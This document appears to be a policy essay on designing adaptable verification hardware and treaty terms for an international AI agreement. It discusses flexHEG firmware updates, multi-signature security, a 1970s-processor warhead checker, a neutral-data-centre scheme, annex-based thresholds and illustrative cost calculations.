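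Dalrymple proposes letting an update permanently rule out certain future policies. Aarne and Petrie discuss a simple version, a ratchet that allows rules only to become more permissive. Chip owners would never have to fear a harsher rule, but governments couldn't tighten the rules if evidence of a new danger emerged. Broader promises are difficult to write in code. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on future rules that favour or harm particular states. Nobody knows how to define such a ban precisely enough for a processor to check.

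Another option is a permanent baseline, a minimal set of rules that every chip can fall back on. In the 2024 proposal's example, the baseline limits only how many chips can work together. Aarne and Petrie compare a baseline to a bill of rights because it would guarantee that people could always run small computations.

But if someone finds a security flaw in the permanent version, nobody can patch it without the users' cooperation, which those who want to exploit the flaw won't give. The baseline's level is also hard to choose. A generous baseline leaves too much outside the treaty's control, while a very strict one protects owners little more than having none. Aarne and Petrie think it would be too difficult to include in early versions of flexHEG.

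A permanent commitment is deliberate lock-in, so it is safest for things that are unlikely to need changing. Under Dalrymple's specification, owners should be able to trust that no future update will let anyone secretly read or alter their data, but the rules about which computations may run should remain open. This division is sensible because designers can promise privacy without knowing what the treaty will prohibit. A compute threshold would be a poor permanent rule because algorithmic progress would soon make it obsolete.

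### The update channel as a target

A malicious update could affect every chip at once, whereas physical tampering has to be done chip by chip. Requiring several signatures on each update helps a lot against stolen keys. If an update needed four of five signatures, and each key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of a thief getting enough keys would be about three in 100,000. Requiring several signatures helps less if one party hides a flaw in the code and the others sign without noticing it.

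Petrie and Aarne also want signatures that could withstand a quantum computer, which might be able to forge today's common types. Designers can't safely leave this feature for a later update, because an attacker who could forge signatures could send out false updates before the real one arrived.

Rival blocs might each supply part of the system. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, everything passes through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use without a matching backdoor in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest this design might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

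Each of these defences makes the equipment more complicated, and therefore harder to check.

### What a 1970s processor can do

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) took the opposite approach and built a device for checking nuclear warheads around an Apple IIe home computer. The computer's 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor.

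They were trying to solve the trust problem between host and inspector that had troubled the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium instrument. Glaser explains in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

The device records the energies of gamma rays from an object and compares them with a template, the pattern from a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. It groups the energies into twelve bins and adds up the differences:

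χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

Here *Mᵢ* is the object's count in bin *i* and *Tᵢ* is the template's count in the same bin. If the template has 400 counts in a bin and the object has 440, that bin adds 1,600 / 400 = 4 to the total. A high total means the object doesn't match the template.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device with small laboratory sources, using a cobalt-60 source as the genuine object and the same source plus a weak caesium-137 source as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. At the count rate they expect in a real inspection, one measurement would take two to three minutes. In a separate comparison, the Apple produced essentially the same spectrum as a modern commercial system.

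The old processor, the 6502, is easier to trust because it is so limited that hiding a second program in it would be extremely difficult. It's also implausible that someone making chips forty years ago planted a flaw to defeat inspection software that didn't exist yet. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and mapped its whole circuit, so inspectors know what a genuine one should look like.

The experiment did not settle whether governments would trust the device. Kütt and Glaser used no plutonium or real warhead, and they had to add two newly designed circuit cards that both sides would need to check. A company still makes the 6502 processor, but somebody could have tampered with a new chip to defeat inspections, so it lacks the main advantage of an old one. Inspectors would need a supply of old chips and a way to prove their age.

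Even simple equipment can be adjusted somewhat. Kütt and Glaser chose a passing threshold of 100 arbitrarily and left the final value to negotiators, who could also change the energy bins. But their device can only compare gamma rays, and a template recorded from a complete warhead wouldn't match Russia's melted-down plutonium.

A 6502 could not monitor an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, though they think a slower one might be enough. Simple devices could still do some of the monitoring. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest putting analog meters on a data centre's power supply, because training tends to draw more power than running finished models and to produce large coordinated peaks. But they say it is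 an open question whether the meters would work if the operator disguised one activity as the other.

### Recording now and deciding later

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues puts the flexibility in a different place. In one of its schemes, narrow-purpose hardware in each data centre's network does a single job, and the parties run changeable tests somewhere else:

1. The network hardware makes a cryptographic commitment, or fingerprint, of the data passing through it, including code and model parameters.
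2. The developer later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there check the data against the fingerprint, run the agreed tests and report only the results.

The parties could change the tests without touching any equipment in the developers' data centres. If the neutral centre's software had a flaw, they would have to find it only once, rather than on each of a million chips.

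Harack and colleagues prefer this kind of hardware to new features inside AI chips because it might take as little as several months to design and install, compared with several years for new chip features. It also doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make it together at an older factory or test it afterwards, whereas nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They still see a use for the confidential computing features that some AI chips already have, and suggest running both methods in parallel.

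The scheme detects violations only after they happen, whereas flexHEG could block a forbidden computation. A new test can examine old work only if the developer kept the data, so a treaty would need storage rules from the start. The neutral data centre would be an obvious target for spies because it would handle both sides' most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues acknowledge many unanswered questions about how difficult, slow and expensive it would be to deploy the network hardware widely.

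They also try to avoid obsolescence by designing for difficult conditions. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. A system that works under all four assumptions should also work under easier conditions.

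Designing for demanding terms protects against a treaty that requires more than the designers expected, but it can make verification look harder than it is. Overly pessimistic American estimates after the 1958 tests led Washington to want more inspections. If AI training stays concentrated in a few enormous sites, a system built to cover every small data centre would be unnecessarily expensive and intrusive.

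| Design | What its builders fix early | What negotiators can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | The processor's connections to the chip | The rules, who must approve changes, how long licences last |
| Vintage warhead checker | Gamma rays as the measured quantity | The reference object, the bins, the pass mark |
| Oxford scheme | What the network hardware records | Which stages of AI work to check, how soon and with how much certainty, and where to put the neutral data centre |

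Harack and colleagues list other open choices, including how much older hardware to cover and whether people or only programs should judge the results. They argue that having so many choices should make a bargain easier to find, because a government can give way on one and gain on another. More choices also mean more to negotiate, and the CTBT's negotiators had far fewer to make about seismology because they could copy a network that experts had already tested.

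### Putting the flexibility in the treaty text

A treaty can make even adaptable equipment hard to change. If the main articles name a type of chip or a number of FLOP, changing either could require every party to ratify an amendment. The usual remedy is to put the aims and basic obligations in the main articles, and the numbers and equipment in annexes that the parties can amend more easily.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* leaves much of the detail to annexes that governments would finalise later, and says that many of its numbers should be treated as guesses. The CTBT also put some technical details outside its main articles, but it listed the monitoring technologies in an article and made the easier procedure for changing technical details available only after entry into force. An AI treaty could avoid both problems by listing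 technologies in an annex and letting signatories amend it before the treaty enters into force.

Annexes can also be too easy to change. A government might reasonably refuse to sign a treaty that let other parties cut a compute threshold a thousandfold by majority vote. An annex could let a technical body adjust the threshold within an agreed range and require a full amendment for any change outside it.

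If flexHEG enforced the treaty, the treaty's voting rules and the chips' approval rules would have to match. Suppose the treaty required all five governments to agree to a new rule, but the chips needed only four signatures. Four governments could then put an illegal rule into effect on the fifth's chips. If the treaty instead required only four votes and the chips needed all five signatures, one government could block a lawful decision by refusing to sign. Negotiators who changed the treaty's voting rules would also need to change the approval rules in the firmware.

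A treaty can also force a review by expiring. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union contained detailed technical requirements and ran for 15 years, with an optional five-year extension. It also allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit advanced AI. The Soviet Union collapsed long before the 15 years were over, and the United States and Russia negotiated two more treaties.

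Fifteen years is too long to keep a compute threshold fixed. If the compute needed for a capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 14 million over that period. A short treaty term would keep the threshold current, but every renewal would give each party a chance to demand concessions or let the treaty lapse. Putting thresholds in annexes that expire every two years, within a treaty that does not expire, would reduce that risk. The old thresholds could stay in force if the parties failed to agree on new ones, much as Aarne and Petrie would extend the life of old firmware.

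### Is adaptability worth the price?

Adaptable systems usually cost more, and nobody knows whether a treaty will ever use them. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision to build them depends on.

A fixed system costs 100 and has a 0.4 probability of fitting the treaty. If it doesn't fit, replacing it costs another 100 and the delay does 120 worth of harm. An adaptable system costs 160, plus 20 if engineers have to adapt it. Waiting for the treaty and then building the right system costs 100, and the delay does the same 120 worth of harm.

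| Option | Cost if the fixed design would fit | Cost if it wouldn't | Expected cost if a treaty is certain | Expected cost if a treaty has probability *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 320 | 232 | 100 + 132*q* |
| Adaptable | 160 | 180 | 172 | 160 + 12*q* |
| Wait | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220*q* |

If a treaty is certain, the adaptable system costs the least and the fixed system costs more than waiting. But waiting costs nothing if no treaty comes. If *q* is the probability of a treaty, the expected cost is 220*q* for waiting and 160 + 12*q* for the adaptable system, so waiting is cheaper when *q* is below about 0.77. Few people would put the probability of a detailed AI treaty that high.

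The answer also depends on the other numbers. If a treaty were certain, the fixed system would beat the adaptable one if its probability of fitting were above 0.7. Test-ban seismologists, who knew they would be measuring ground motion, may have been in that position. If the harm from delay were 500 instead of 120, waiting would beat the adaptable system only when *q* was below about 0.27. People who expect AI to become dangerous within a few years therefore have good reason to favour building early, even if they think a treaty is unlikely.

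The calculation also assumes that building a system doesn't affect whether a treaty happens. Advocates of early work reject this. Scher and Thiergart think effective verification could help bring about agreements, and Fist and colleagues argue from nuclear arms control that governments often won't sign until they can verify compliance.

A fairly small increase in the chance of a treaty could reverse the result. Suppose a treaty would be worth 1,000 and has a 30% chance if nobody prepares. The expected value of waiting is then 0.3 × (1,000 − 220), or 234. If having the adaptable system raised the chance to 40%, the expected value of building it would be 0.4 × (1,000 − 12) − 160, or about 235. Nobody can measure such an effect reliably, though, and it may be zero. The Trilateral Initiative's plutonium test, for example, was never used in a treaty.

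### Low-regret preparation

Governments could also fund only research now and build the system later. If spending 20 on research now halved the later delay cost from 120 to 60, the expected cost would be 20 + 160*q*. That is lower than the expected cost of either waiting or building the adaptable system for any *q* between about 0.33 and 0.95.

This is roughly the strategy that Fist and colleagues recommend in their report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They wrote it after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the ability to "pace" AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Fist and colleagues are unsure how serious the risk is, so they look for measures that would be worth taking even if it turned out to be small. Their criteria are that a measure should:

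- Target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks don't appear
- Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- Avoid creating a regulator that is likely to misuse its power

Several of the 23 recommendations concern verification. The US government and industry would form a consortium to fund research, run prize competitions and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work in the field. The price of equipment is another obstacle, since a full rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than fitting new hardware to every large data centre.

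Their most useful idea for avoiding lock-in is a competition based on mock agreements. Each team would get a small computing cluster and try to verify that the other teams were following a series of invented rules. Teams could win prizes for catching cheats and for cheating undetected. One rule might allow teams to run models but not train them, and another might forbid work on making viruses more dangerous. A tool that worked for only one of these rules would be a risky investment. The competition would give designers some evidence of how likely a design is to fit the final treaty, a probability that the cost calculation had to assume.

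Mock rules are guesses about a treaty, and in this plan they would come from AI companies and national governments, with no guarantee that China would take part. Fist and colleagues admit that American government involvement could make other countries trust the technology less, but they think speed matters more. They also recommend tighter controls on selling chips to China, compulsory location checks and more spying on Chinese AI developers. These measures could add to Beijing's suspicion of any verification equipment with American origins, a possible regret that their criteria leave out.

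One proposal is for Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to discuss which verification technologies each side would use and whether the two countries or a third party should do the auditing. The United States could then learn, before paying to build a design, whether China would reject it whatever its technical merits.
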